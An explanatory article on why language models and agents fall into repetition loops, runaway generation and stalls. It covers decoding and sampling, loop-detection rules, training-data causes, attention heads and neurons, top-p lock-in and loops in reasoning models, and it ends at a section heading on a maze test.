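# Repetition loops and runaway generation in language models and agents given open-ended, self-referential instructions

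## What are repetition loops, runaway generation and agent stalls?

A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and their output usually ends at a sensible point. But a model may repeat one sentence until an outside limit cuts it off, keep restating a single idea in different words, or continue producing new material long after it has answered the question. Programs that let a model act, for instance by running code, can get stuck in a related way, taking step after step without making progress on the task. People tend to call all of these "loops", but they are different failures that need to be distinguished.

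### How a model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary coming next. The program around it picks one, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Hugging Face's *Text generation*, a guide from the company that hosts many openly available models, explains that this repeats until the model produces a special stop token or the text reaches a preset length. Developers can add other stopping rules, but those are the only two by default. Nothing in the process checks whether the latest paragraph is a copy of the one before, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out in a guide to repetition.

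Picking the token is called decoding. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw at random, so that a token with probability 0.5 comes up half the time, and a setting called temperature makes that draw more or less random. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

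In a companion guide, Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens, whose probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.73, 0.18, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.003, so the most likely token is now chosen nearly three times in four. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software uses greedy decoding instead.

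Truncation sampling discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, such as three. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so the number kept varies from step to step. With *p* at 0.80, the toy case again keeps three tokens, because the first two add up to only 0.75.

A model learns these probabilities in training. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The assistant still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. A chat template formats that sequence as a conversation, with special markers showing where each message begins and ends.

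The chat template matters a good deal to whether a model stops. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models very short prompts such as "Let's think step by step." Inside a chat template, the models often replied with a brief question about what the user wanted. Without a template, they produced long stretches of computer code, fiction or exam questions, and some of this text broke down into repetition. Raschka warns that if a template has the wrong end-of-turn marker, a model may write both sides of a conversation indefinitely. Changing the temperature won't fix this because it is a software bug.

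A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. An agent is a model that a program runs repeatedly, carrying out the model's requests to use tools (searching, editing a file, running a test) and feeding back the results. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Looping is therefore normal for an agent, and becomes a problem only when the agent stops making progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in guidance that Willison quotes in *Building effective agents* that an agent's run often ends when the task is complete, but that developers commonly also set a maximum number of rounds.

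### Four kinds of failure

In a *verbatim loop*, a model repeats the same string over and over. For example, a model asked for directions to the museum might answer, "Turn left at the bank. Turn left at the bank. Turn left at the bank," and so on.

In a *semantic loop*, a model keeps returning to the same idea or step in different words. Asked to choose a day for a meeting, it might write: "Tuesday suits everyone except Ana. We need Ana, so Tuesday is out. Then again, the others are all free on Tuesday. But that leaves Ana." The last two sentences restate the first in different words and bring the model no closer to choosing a day.

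*Runaway generation* is output that continues until an outside limit ends it, whether or not it repeats. For example, a model asked to name a kitten might suggest Misty, then name a second kitten, write a feeding plan for both, and start a history of cats in Egypt before the length limit cuts it off.

An agent *stalls* when it keeps acting without making progress on its task. For example, an agent told to fix a failing test might read the error log, rename a variable and run the test, which fails. It might then open the log with a different command, tidy a comment and run the test again, which fails in the same way. Each message is short and complete, with new wording.

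That last example is a stall with no verbatim loop or runaway output. It may well contain a semantic loop, if the agent keeps returning to one wrong theory of the bug, but the agent could also spend the afternoon on a series of unrelated, useless ideas. An agent can also repeat itself exactly without being stalled, for example by sending the same query every minute to check whether a long computation has finished, as long as the computation is progressing.

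The other failures can also occur separately. Output can run away without repeating itself. In an example from the Hugging Face guide, a model given "A sequence of numbers: 1, 2" counts correctly up to 16, where a limit of 50 new tokens cuts it off. A verbatim loop can also end without running away. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models received strings of garbled characters from mixed scripts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the fragment "Short" dozens of times in its reasoning, then described the input as nonsense, asked the user to clarify and stopped, all within 636 tokens. The meeting planner above could also end its semantic loop at any moment by settling on Wednesday.

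In practice, these failures often occur together. In Kwon and Zou's experiment, more than 96% of the outputs that fell into consecutive repetition continued repeating until the token limit. Eshra and colleagues show a response from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B that combines a semantic loop with runaway generation. The model considered whether to mention a copy-paste error, then a test, then spam, and kept repeating the same pattern with new words until it reached the cap of 20,003 tokens. One failure can also turn into another. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) traced reasoning models that began to repeat ideas before they repeated sentences word for word.

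Runaway generation has a catch in its definition, because whether a limit ends the output depends on where somebody put the limit. Hugging Face's software stops after 20 new tokens unless told otherwise, and a perfectly healthy answer will often be longer than that. Raising the limit helps to separate the cases. When Eshra and colleagues moved theirs from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens for one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share of responses reaching it fell only from 16% to 11.5%. Most of those long answers, in other words, probably weren't about to finish. (The prompts were the garbled strings, so neither figure is an estimate of how often this happens to ordinary users.)

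### Counting repetition

Measuring how often models loop requires a rule for what counts as a loop. One common approach uses *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens (or words, in some studies). In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if some 30-gram appears at least 20 times anywhere in it. Kwon and Zou instead look for a phrase of at least 10 characters that occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output.

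In an invented example, a model writes "The door is locked. " eight times and nothing else. If each word and full stop counts as one token, the output has 40 tokens, and a 30-gram covers six copies of the sentence. Even counting overlaps, the most frequent 30-gram occurs only three times, so the output is not a loop under the first rule, which requires 20 occurrences. It is a loop under the second rule because the sentence is 20 characters long with its trailing space, occurs eight times in a row, and fills the whole output. The model would have to write the sentence 25 times for the output to count as a loop under both rules.

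The two rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a collection of 20 recipes has the same 30-token allergy warning at the end of each recipe, the first rule flags the collection because the warning appears 20 times. The second rule doesn't, because a different recipe separates each warning from the next.

A third kind of measure is how much the text can be compressed. A compression program replaces repeated stretches with short references to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks a lot. The compression ratio is the compressed length divided by the original length, and a lower ratio means more repetition. Zlib, a widely used compressor, shrinks the example of the eight locked doors from 160 bytes to about 30, a ratio of roughly 0.19. A longer loop would have an even lower ratio, because the compressor's fixed overhead would be smaller relative to the original length.

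*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the compression ratio with the type–token ratio, the number of different tokens divided by the total (here 5 out of 40, or 0.125). Output is capped at 2,500 tokens, and a response counts as a loop only if it also reaches 2,480. This definition requires runaway generation, so it excludes loops that the model leaves early.

Eshra and colleagues measure length and repetition separately, scoring repetition from 0 to 1. For *n* = 2, 3 and 4, they compute the share of *n*-grams that are distinct, then multiply the three shares and subtract the result from 1. The sample has five distinct *n*-grams of each size, out of 39, 38 and 37, so its score is 1 − (5/39 × 5/38 × 5/37), or about 0.998, which is above their threshold of 0.99.

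| Rule | What the sample gives | What the rule requires | Loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | A 30-gram that appears 3 times | 20 times | No |
| Kwon and Zou | 20 characters, 8 times in a row, 100% of output | 10 characters, 5 times in a row, 5% of output | Yes |
| Eshra and colleagues | Repetition score of 0.998 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Low diversity, but only 40 tokens | Low diversity and 2,480 tokens | No |

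Whether a text counts as a loop therefore depends on the rule, and so do published loop rates. Pipis and colleagues varied their rule on competition mathematics problems with greedy decoding. Under the standard rule, the reasoning model QwQ-32B looped in 4% of responses. When they required only a 10-gram that appears 10 times, the rate rose to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that repeated an algebraic expression because the problem called for it. Stricter rules can miss real loops. Requiring 60 copies of the 30-gram instead of 20 lowered the rate for another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from 37% to 22%.

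False alarms are hard to avoid because normal text contains repetition. In a purely random sequence, the longest repeated stretch grows with the logarithm of the length, but in natural language it grows faster, according to earlier work reviewed in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026). Tables and code repeat even more. A program that sets up an empty chessboard may contain eight identical rows of zeros, which is enough to trigger Kwon and Zou's rule if the rows make up a twentieth of the answer. A table with "not applicable" in many consecutive rows can also trigger it, as can a correct answer to a request for 1/7 to a hundred decimal places, which repeats the digits 142857. For this reason, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which tests a way of suppressing verbatim loops, includes prompts whose right answer requires repetition, such as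 exact copying and structured formatting.

Semantic loops pose the opposite problem. All of these measures check only the surface of the text, so for quite a while they would all miss the meeting planner who can't settle on Tuesday. Stalls are even harder to detect, because detecting one requires checking the state of the task (such as whether the test passes yet) as well as what the agent wrote.

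### Open-ended and self-referential instructions

An instruction is open-ended, in the sense relevant to stopping, if it contains no end condition. "Keep telling me facts about rivers" is an example, whereas "Tell me five facts about rivers" sets a limit. Kwon and Zou use the term more loosely, for a prompt that sets no specific task and has no single correct answer. Their definition would include a request for a hundred words about anything, even though that request specifies where to stop.

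An instruction is self-referential if its subject is the model or the model's own output. "Describe in one sentence what kind of program you are" is self-referential but has a clear end. The request about rivers is open-ended but isn't about the model. "Write about your own thoughts and don't stop" is both self-referential and open-ended, and "What is the capital of Peru?" is neither.

Open-endedness and self-reference are easy to confuse because the prompts that people find most interesting tend to have both. For example, one of the tests that Xu and colleagues built tells a model to write a draft, correct it, expand it and repeat. The model works on its own draft, and the last step sends it back to the beginning. If a model loops on such a prompt, the cause could be the lack of a stopping point, the self-reference, the instruction to repeat, or some mixture of these. Separating them requires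 a comparison that changes one property and keeps the others fixed.

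## Why does a model that has repeated itself keep repeating?

A model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own output. If that text contains the same sentence twice, a third copy becomes fairly likely, and writing it makes a fourth even more likely. Several research groups have measured this effect, but they disagree about why models learn it and why some outputs fall into a loop while others don't.

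### The most probable text is dull

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) documented this repetition in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from the same year. They gave it the opening of a spoof news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and used beam search to search for the most probable continuation. Beam search tracks several candidates at once (32 in this case) and returns the one with the highest overall probability. The result started like a press report about a scientific paper, then repeated the name of Mexico's national university again and again.

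This was puzzling because developers train a model to give real text a high probability, so one might expect the most probable text to read like very good prose. But when Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability of each token, it jumped up and down in human text, which had plenty of unlikely words, and stayed high in the beam-search text.

The most probable text needn't be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but 100 tosses will usually give about 60. Always choosing the most probable word is like predicting heads every time, in that each choice is sensible but the whole sequence doesn't look like something a person would write.

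Sampling from the full distribution led to incoherence rather than repetition. GPT-2 gave a tiny probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, but together these probabilities were large enough that the program eventually drew one. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p (nucleus) sampling as a compromise. Of the methods they compared, it produced text closest to human text in predictability.

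They also noted that repetition is less of a problem in translation, where the input largely determines the output, than in continuing a story. When they widened the beam search to 64 candidates or more, GPT-2 tended to end the text immediately after the prompt, so searching for the most probable text could produce either an endless loop or nothing.

### Each copy makes the next more likely

The coin explains dull text but not loops, because one toss has no effect on the next, whereas each token changes the probabilities of those that follow. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rose each time the phrase recurred, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones. In 2022, Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement in detail. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who built LoopGuard.)

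Instead of waiting for a model to loop, they pasted copies of a sentence into its context and read off the probabilities for the next copy. One of their examples is "I love oranges." They compared

P(oranges | I love) with P(oranges | I love oranges. I love).

Both contexts end with the same two words, but the longer one also contains an earlier copy of the sentence, including its ending.

Xu and colleagues did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, repeating each one 100 times. Their model had 750 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For every copy they calculated the average probability of its tokens. If a sentence has *L* tokens, and *xₙ,ₗ* is token *l* of copy *n*, the average is

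TPₙ = (1/*L*) Σₗ P(*xₙ,ₗ* | all the text before it).

They also counted how many tokens had become more probable than they were the first time, and how many of those greedy decoding would now pick.

A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three collections. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. It rose even for random strings, but it rose faster for real sentences and reached a high ceiling within a few copies. In general, the more probable a sentence was at the start, the more strongly repetition reinforced it.

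This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops. It writes the sentences the model rates most probable, and those reinforce themselves most. Xu and colleagues added copies of a sentence and changed nothing else, so the effect of adding copies is causal. The link between a sentence's initial probability and how strongly it reinforces itself is a correlation, because probable and improbable sentences may differ in other ways too.

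Newer models behave the same way. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated the measurement on eleven post-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and continued to 200 copies. By then, the odds in favor of a typical token continuing the loop ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to tens of millions to 1 in Gemma-2-9B. The contexts contained only the copies, so these odds don't estimate how often a chatbot loops in normal use, but they suggest that a loop is hard to leave once it has run for a while.

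### Why models learn to repeat

Models can't simply be imitating loops in their training text, because edited prose contains hardly any. In the Wikipedia collection that Xu and colleagues used, the rate of back-to-back repeated sentences is 0.02%. But human writing often repeats words and phrases, as when an article about generals keeps using the word "generals".

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that models learn to loop from ordinary repetition in their training data. They measured repetition as the share of pairs of adjacent words that repeat an earlier pair. For example, "the tide is high the tide is high" contains seven pairs, three of which repeat earlier ones, so its score is 3/7, or 43%.

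In one study, researchers sorted each of five text collections from least to most repetitive, cut it into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. This alone doesn't prove that repetition in the training text caused the difference, because the more repetitive parts may also differ in subject or style.

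Li and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. During training, they randomly blocked attention to phrases that occurred more than once, with a probability of 60%. The model still had to predict the same text, but it could rely less on the repeated phrases. As a control, they blocked attention to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. Then they let each model write with greedy decoding and measured the repetition:

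| Training text | Normal training | Random tokens blocked | Repeated phrases blocked | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Wikitext-103) | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal texts (FreeLaw) | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

Blocking repeated phrases had a far larger effect than blocking random tokens. This is good causal evidence that models learn to rely on repetition during training, and that this reliance contributes to loops. That reliance doesn't explain all of the repetition, since even the best model in the table repeated itself nearly three times as much as people do.

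The change also made the models worse at predicting real text. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose from 22 to 28 on Wikipedia, so copying is evidently useful. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs. About half were grammatical, such as an article with a preposition. The rest split fairly evenly between words tied to the topic and phrases with few alternatives in English, such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence made a noticeable difference only to the topic words. So a model seems to learn to copy from earlier text mainly because names and subjects recur, and a loop is the same behavior in a context where the text shouldn't repeat.

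Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, emphasise the order in which a model learns. Standard likelihood training adjusts a model to give the actual next token a higher probability. When they trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, it quickly learned to predict words that had already appeared, and at one early stage it predicted such words at about 90% of positions. It learned to predict new words only later.

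Developers often stop training when a model no longer improves on text held back for testing. In this experiment, the model was still predicting far too many repeats at that point. Further training brought repetition closer to the human level, but by then the model had overfitted to its 1,000 passages and its writing no longer fitted the prompts. On this view, loops are partly a sign of incomplete learning, because copying is simple and other patterns take longer to learn.

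Guan and Huang also trained models on three versions of the Wikipedia data and measured how often greedy decoding got stuck in a loop. The rate was 60% after training on normal passages and 96% after training on unrelated sentences in random order. It fell to 1.7% when they also chose the unrelated sentences so that neighbouring ones shared almost no words.

Repetition in the training data fits the differences between the models at least as well as the paper's explanation, which is how well each model had learned non-repetitive patterns longer than a sentence. The model that looped most also had the most repetitive training text. In its random-order data, 32% of tokens had already appeared within the previous 128 tokens, compared with 12.5% in the normal passages. Removing nearly all local repetition from the data also removed nearly all the loops.

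Li and colleagues go further and argue that likelihood training isn't the root of the problem. The models that learned without full access to repeated phrases also used likelihood training, but they repeated themselves much less, so the method doesn't have to produce severe repetition. It can still contribute, because a model trained this way will learn to copy whenever copying improves its predictions. The two explanations are compatible, since the data contain a useful pattern and training picks it up early because it is simple.

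Other tests by Li and colleagues are less decisive. They used an existing training method that discourages a model from reusing any earlier word, which had cut the repetition score on Wikipedia from 47% to 12%. The score was 18% when they applied the method only to repeated words and 23% when they applied it to an equal number of random earlier words. Targeting repeated words reduced repetition more, but the gap was much smaller than in the attention experiment.

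They also examined post-training, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The base model's repetition score was 48%. Training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered the score to 15%, while training it instead on instructions built from more repetitive Wikipedia text raised the score to 54%. Instruction training therefore didn't reduce repetition by itself, and the content of the examples seems to have mattered.

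### Running out of answers

None of this explains why a loop starts where it does in an output. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that models fall back on repetition when they lack the knowledge to continue. To test this, they asked models for more facts than exist. One prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. They then labelled each item in the model's list as correct, invented or repeated.

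In lists written by the largest model in Pythia, a family of open models built for research, correct answers usually came first, then invented ones, then repeats. For every combination of model and question set they tested, Ivgi and colleagues found that this order was very unlikely to be due to chance.

Pythia's developers trained all eight sizes of the model on the same data in the same way, so differences in training data can't explain why the smaller models repeated themselves more and the larger ones invented more. A similar shift happened during training. An early version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model mostly repeated itself, while later versions gave more correct answers and more invented ones. This fits well with Guan and Huang's finding that copying comes first. Perhaps a model that has no better prediction falls back on the simplest pattern it has learned.

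One weakness is that Ivgi and colleagues created conditions in which a model ought to be uncertain but did not measure its uncertainty directly. Self-reinforcement alone would also tend to put repeats near the end of a list, because the model has more earlier items to copy by then. When the researchers dropped the number 25 from their prompts, the difference between smaller and larger models remained, so the impossible target wasn't the only cause.

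The same sequence can occur when a question does have enough answers. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, for the 88 official constellations. In one output, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans", still numbered correctly.

A looping model can be uncertain about the answer even when it gives the next token a very high probability. A model listing constellations may have no good candidate for the 48th, but after ten lines of "Volans", an eleventh is easy to predict. A lack of knowledge could then explain how the loop starts, and self-reinforcement could explain why it continues.

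This also means that removing the repetition doesn't supply the missing knowledge. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature, the models repeated themselves less but made up more answers, and some correct answers disappeared. Readers may also find a made-up constellation harder to notice than one repeated forty times.

### Inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that do the copying. Attention is divided among many components called heads, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own way. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the text "The tide is high. The tide is", an induction head at the second "is" attends to "high", which followed the first "is", and makes "high" more likely to come next. Each further copy of the sentence adds another match.

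Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested whether induction heads contribute to loops. To find these heads, they fed Llama-3.1-8B random token sequences, each repeated four times, and scored every head by how much it attended to the token that had come next in an earlier copy. They then took 100 texts that had become repetitive under greedy decoding and switched off the 31 highest-scoring of the model's 1,024 heads at the point where the repetition began. This sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts.

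This is a causal result, but switching off random heads also reduced repetition to some extent, and switching off a larger share of the induction heads brought some of it back. The intervention also impaired in-context learning, the model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Doan and colleagues tested this ability by asking the model to recognise patterns such as "X H X H". Without the 31 heads, the share of patterns it recognised fell by 53 to 77 percentage points.

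Other studies focus on neurons, the many small units that process information between the attention steps. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before repetition began and the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and in Gemma-2B the top few grew more active as the repetition continued.

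That is only a correlation, since the neurons could be reacting to repetition without causing it. To test for causation, Hiraoka and Inui switched the neurons off at the start of a loop, which reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Boosting them in normal text made models repeat themselves. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then went back to copy text from before the intervention. Boosting random neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, though less, so disturbing a network in almost any way may push it towards a loop. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that the neurons linked to repetition account for roughly 30% of the problem.

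In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with patterns of activity instead of single neurons. Repetition fell when they deactivated the patterns they had linked to it.

How the heads and neurons work together is less clear. Hiraoka and Inui found that the positions of the two in the network partly overlapped in Gemma-2B but not in two other models. Doan and colleagues later switched off both groups at once, and in three of their five tasks the model lost more than 90% of its ability to recognise patterns. They suggest that the heads detect a repetition and then activate the neurons. But the result would look much the same if heads and neurons contributed separately, so it doesn't establish the order. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced repetition with little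 harm to in-context learning.

Models may also enter a loop in more than one way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the opening 50 characters of thousands of human sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It repeated itself in 82% of cases. They then made new prompts, each containing one of the repeated passages twice. The model produced the same loop by simply copying the passage as it had when continuing natural text.

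After natural text, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start. In the copying condition, their probability was low at first and jumped once the passage had appeared twice. Some attention heads favoured the loop in both conditions, and others in only one. Under top-p sampling, when the prompt already contained several copies, the model kept producing the same passage in the copying condition. In the natural condition it still produced repetition, but often of a different passage.

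The evidence about attention heads is correlational. Mahaut and Franzon estimated which token each head favoured but didn't switch any heads off, and any two different prompts will probably activate somewhat different heads. Their sampling test did intervene, but on the choice of tokens rather than on the network. They tested only Pythia models, and the two conditions looked more alike in the smallest one. They have shown that identical loops can develop differently, but not yet that separate mechanisms cause them.

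Experiments on Gemma 4 also provide evidence against a single loop circuit. Lazaridis and colleagues permanently altered components that seemed to promote or resist looping in each of four models, from two neurons in the smallest model to 1,062 in the largest. On prompts and random seeds not used to choose the changes, the number of loops fell from 46 in 384 outputs to 12. For one of the four models, random changes of the same size worked about as well. When the researchers repeated their search on other looping outputs from the same models, they found different layers and largely different neurons. The edits reduce loops, but the search doesn't reliably identify a part of the network that causes them.

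Repetition doesn't always sustain itself. Models asked to repeat a single word often drift into unrelated text. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), this happens because a long run of one word disrupts the circuit that makes models give unusually high attention to the first token of a text. That attention helps keep their writing fluent.

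### When a loop can't end

When a program draws from the full distribution, every other token keeps some probability, so no loop is strictly permanent. The chance that a loop survives is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the repeated sentence has ten tokens, and each continues the loop with a probability of 0.99. The chance of another complete copy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and if that chance stays constant, the model will write about nine more copies on average. At 0.9999 per token, the average is about 1,000 more copies, or 10,000 tokens, and many programs would reach their length limit first.

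Greedy decoding always picks the model's top choice for the next token, so the same input always gives the same next token. A model can take in only a limited number of recent tokens, called its context window. Suppose a four-token window contains "tick tock tick tock" and the top choice is "tick". If the program drops the oldest token to make room, the window becomes "tock tick tock tick". If the top choice is now "tock", adding it returns the window to "tick tock tick tock". The model then has the same input as it did two steps earlier, so it produces "tick tock" again and keeps repeating it for as long as generation continues.

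Each full trip around the cycle returns the context window to the same state, which mathematicians call a fixed point. *Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2025) proves that under greedy decoding, a cycle will continue forever if and only if it is still going after *b* + *c* + *w* tokens, where *b* is the number of tokens the model writes before the cycle begins, *c* is the length of the cycle and *w* is the number of tokens the window holds. By then the original prompt has left the window and only the loop remains. Prompts can also be written to induce such states.

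The proof applies only once the loop has filled the context window. Until then, each copy makes the context longer, so the model never receives exactly the same input twice and could still stop repeating. Many current models have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a length limit will usually end the output long before the loop fills the window.

Top-p sampling can close off the exit much sooner. Suppose the top-p setting is 0.9, the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.88 and its closest rival has 0.05. The first falls short of 0.9 alone, so the program keeps both, for a total of 0.93. It then rescales them to add up to 1:

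0.88 / 0.93 ≈ 0.946 and 0.05 / 0.93 ≈ 0.054.

The chance of leaving the loop at this token is now about 5%, compared with 12% before truncation. Suppose the looping token's probability rises to 0.92 after another copy. That alone exceeds 0.9, so the program discards every other token and rescales 0.92 to 1. The model still gives the alternatives a combined probability of 8%, but the program can no longer choose any of them, including the stop token, unless it is part of the loop.

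The model can leave a loop as long as at least one of the loop's tokens has a probability below the top-p threshold. Chen and Wang call a position locked when top-p sampling leaves only the looping token to choose from. They proved that, for any top-p setting above 0.5, a position locks if and only if the token's probability reaches that setting. Lowering the temperature can lock a position earlier. Hugging Face's software applies temperature before top-p by default. In that order, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, an original probability of about 0.82 guarantees a lock.

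Under these artificial conditions, with top-p at 0.9, half of the test sentences locked at every position after between 5 and 71 copies, depending on the model. In a longer test of 200 copies that also included passages such as dialogue and code, between 71% and 100% of passages were locked throughout the last ten copies measured, while none were without truncation. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to avoid loops, can therefore make an existing loop impossible to leave.

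Still, a loop can reach the length limit without a lock. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output, such as tables and lists, and generated 360 responses per model at each setting. With the developers' recommended settings, which include truncation, 59 responses from Qwen3-4B and 54 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until the limit. With truncation removed and the temperature kept at 0.6, no position could lock, but 53 and 40 responses still looped until the limit. Also raising the temperature to 1 lowered the numbers to 24 and 0, but Llama then produced only 47% of the requested items, down from 66%.

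## Why did loops return with reasoning models?

Some reasoning models loop far more than the chat models they come from. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, rarely loops on competition mathematics, but its reasoning version loops in 43% of responses under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues reported this in December 2025 and attributed such loops to steps that a model has not properly learned to take. In January 2026, Duan and colleagues gave a different explanation, based on what happens inside a model before and during a loop.

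### Small models and hard problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They drew 20 samples per setting at a range of temperatures and let each response run to 30,000 tokens. At temperature zero, the models looped this often:

| Model | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
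| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

In both model families that come in several sizes, the smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models were trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B, a method called distillation. If they were only copying loops from that material, they should loop about as often as QwQ-32B. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped more than seven times as often, so most of its looping probably comes from errors in learning.

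Models looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then kept repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." This looks more like trouble with stopping than with the mathematics, and a model that solves more problems has more opportunities to fail this way.

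The pattern for size and distillation also held on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made little difference in the one family where the researchers could check. Phi-4-reasoning had a looping rate of 43%, compared with 45% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had the extra training.

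### A hard step and an easy way back

One of the AIME problems pairs up the letters A to L at random, puts each pair in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word, and asks for the probability that the last word in the alphabetical list contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings. Then it explained twice how to form a word from two letters, restated the question a few times, and repeated the explanation for the rest of its output. It never made the useful observation that G can be in the last word only if no two of the letters H to L form a pair.

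Pipis and colleagues cut this response off where the final loop began and had the student and the teacher each continue it five times with greedy decoding. (In principle greedy decoding always gives the same continuation, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change it.) The student looped every time, while the teacher never looped and reached the right answer in one of its two distinct continuations. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a useful insight. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

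Their explanation starts from the fact that going back is easier to learn than going forward. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text goes back over old ground with probability *p* and takes the correct next step with probability 1 − *p*. The correct step depends on the problem, and there are *n* candidates, each correct equally often. A model that can't tell which problem calls for which candidate has to hedge. If it gives the backward step a probability of *q₀* and candidate *i* a probability of *qᵢ*, its average training loss is

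−*p* log *q₀* − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) Σᵢ log *qᵢ*.

The loss is lowest when *q₀* = *p* and every *qᵢ* = (1 − *p*)/*n*. At this minimum, the model splits the probability of going forward *n* ways but gives the backward step, which looks the same whatever the problem, the full probability *p*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, each forward candidate has probability 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the backward step has 0.3, so greedy decoding goes back. Each time the model returns to the same point, it goes back again if nothing has changed. The training text went forward in 70% of cases, and a model that had learned it perfectly would always go forward under greedy decoding. Three candidates are enough to cause the problem, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23, which is still below 0.3.

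This may also explain why loops returned with reasoning models. A loop of this kind needs both a hard step and a backward step that is common in the training text. Backward steps are rare in ordinary chat answers but common in reasoning traces, which are full of restatements, second thoughts and fresh starts because developers want models that check their work. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a plausible reason for the difference between Phi-4 and its reasoning version, though the two also differ in other ways, including the length of their outputs.

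### Testing the idea on a maze

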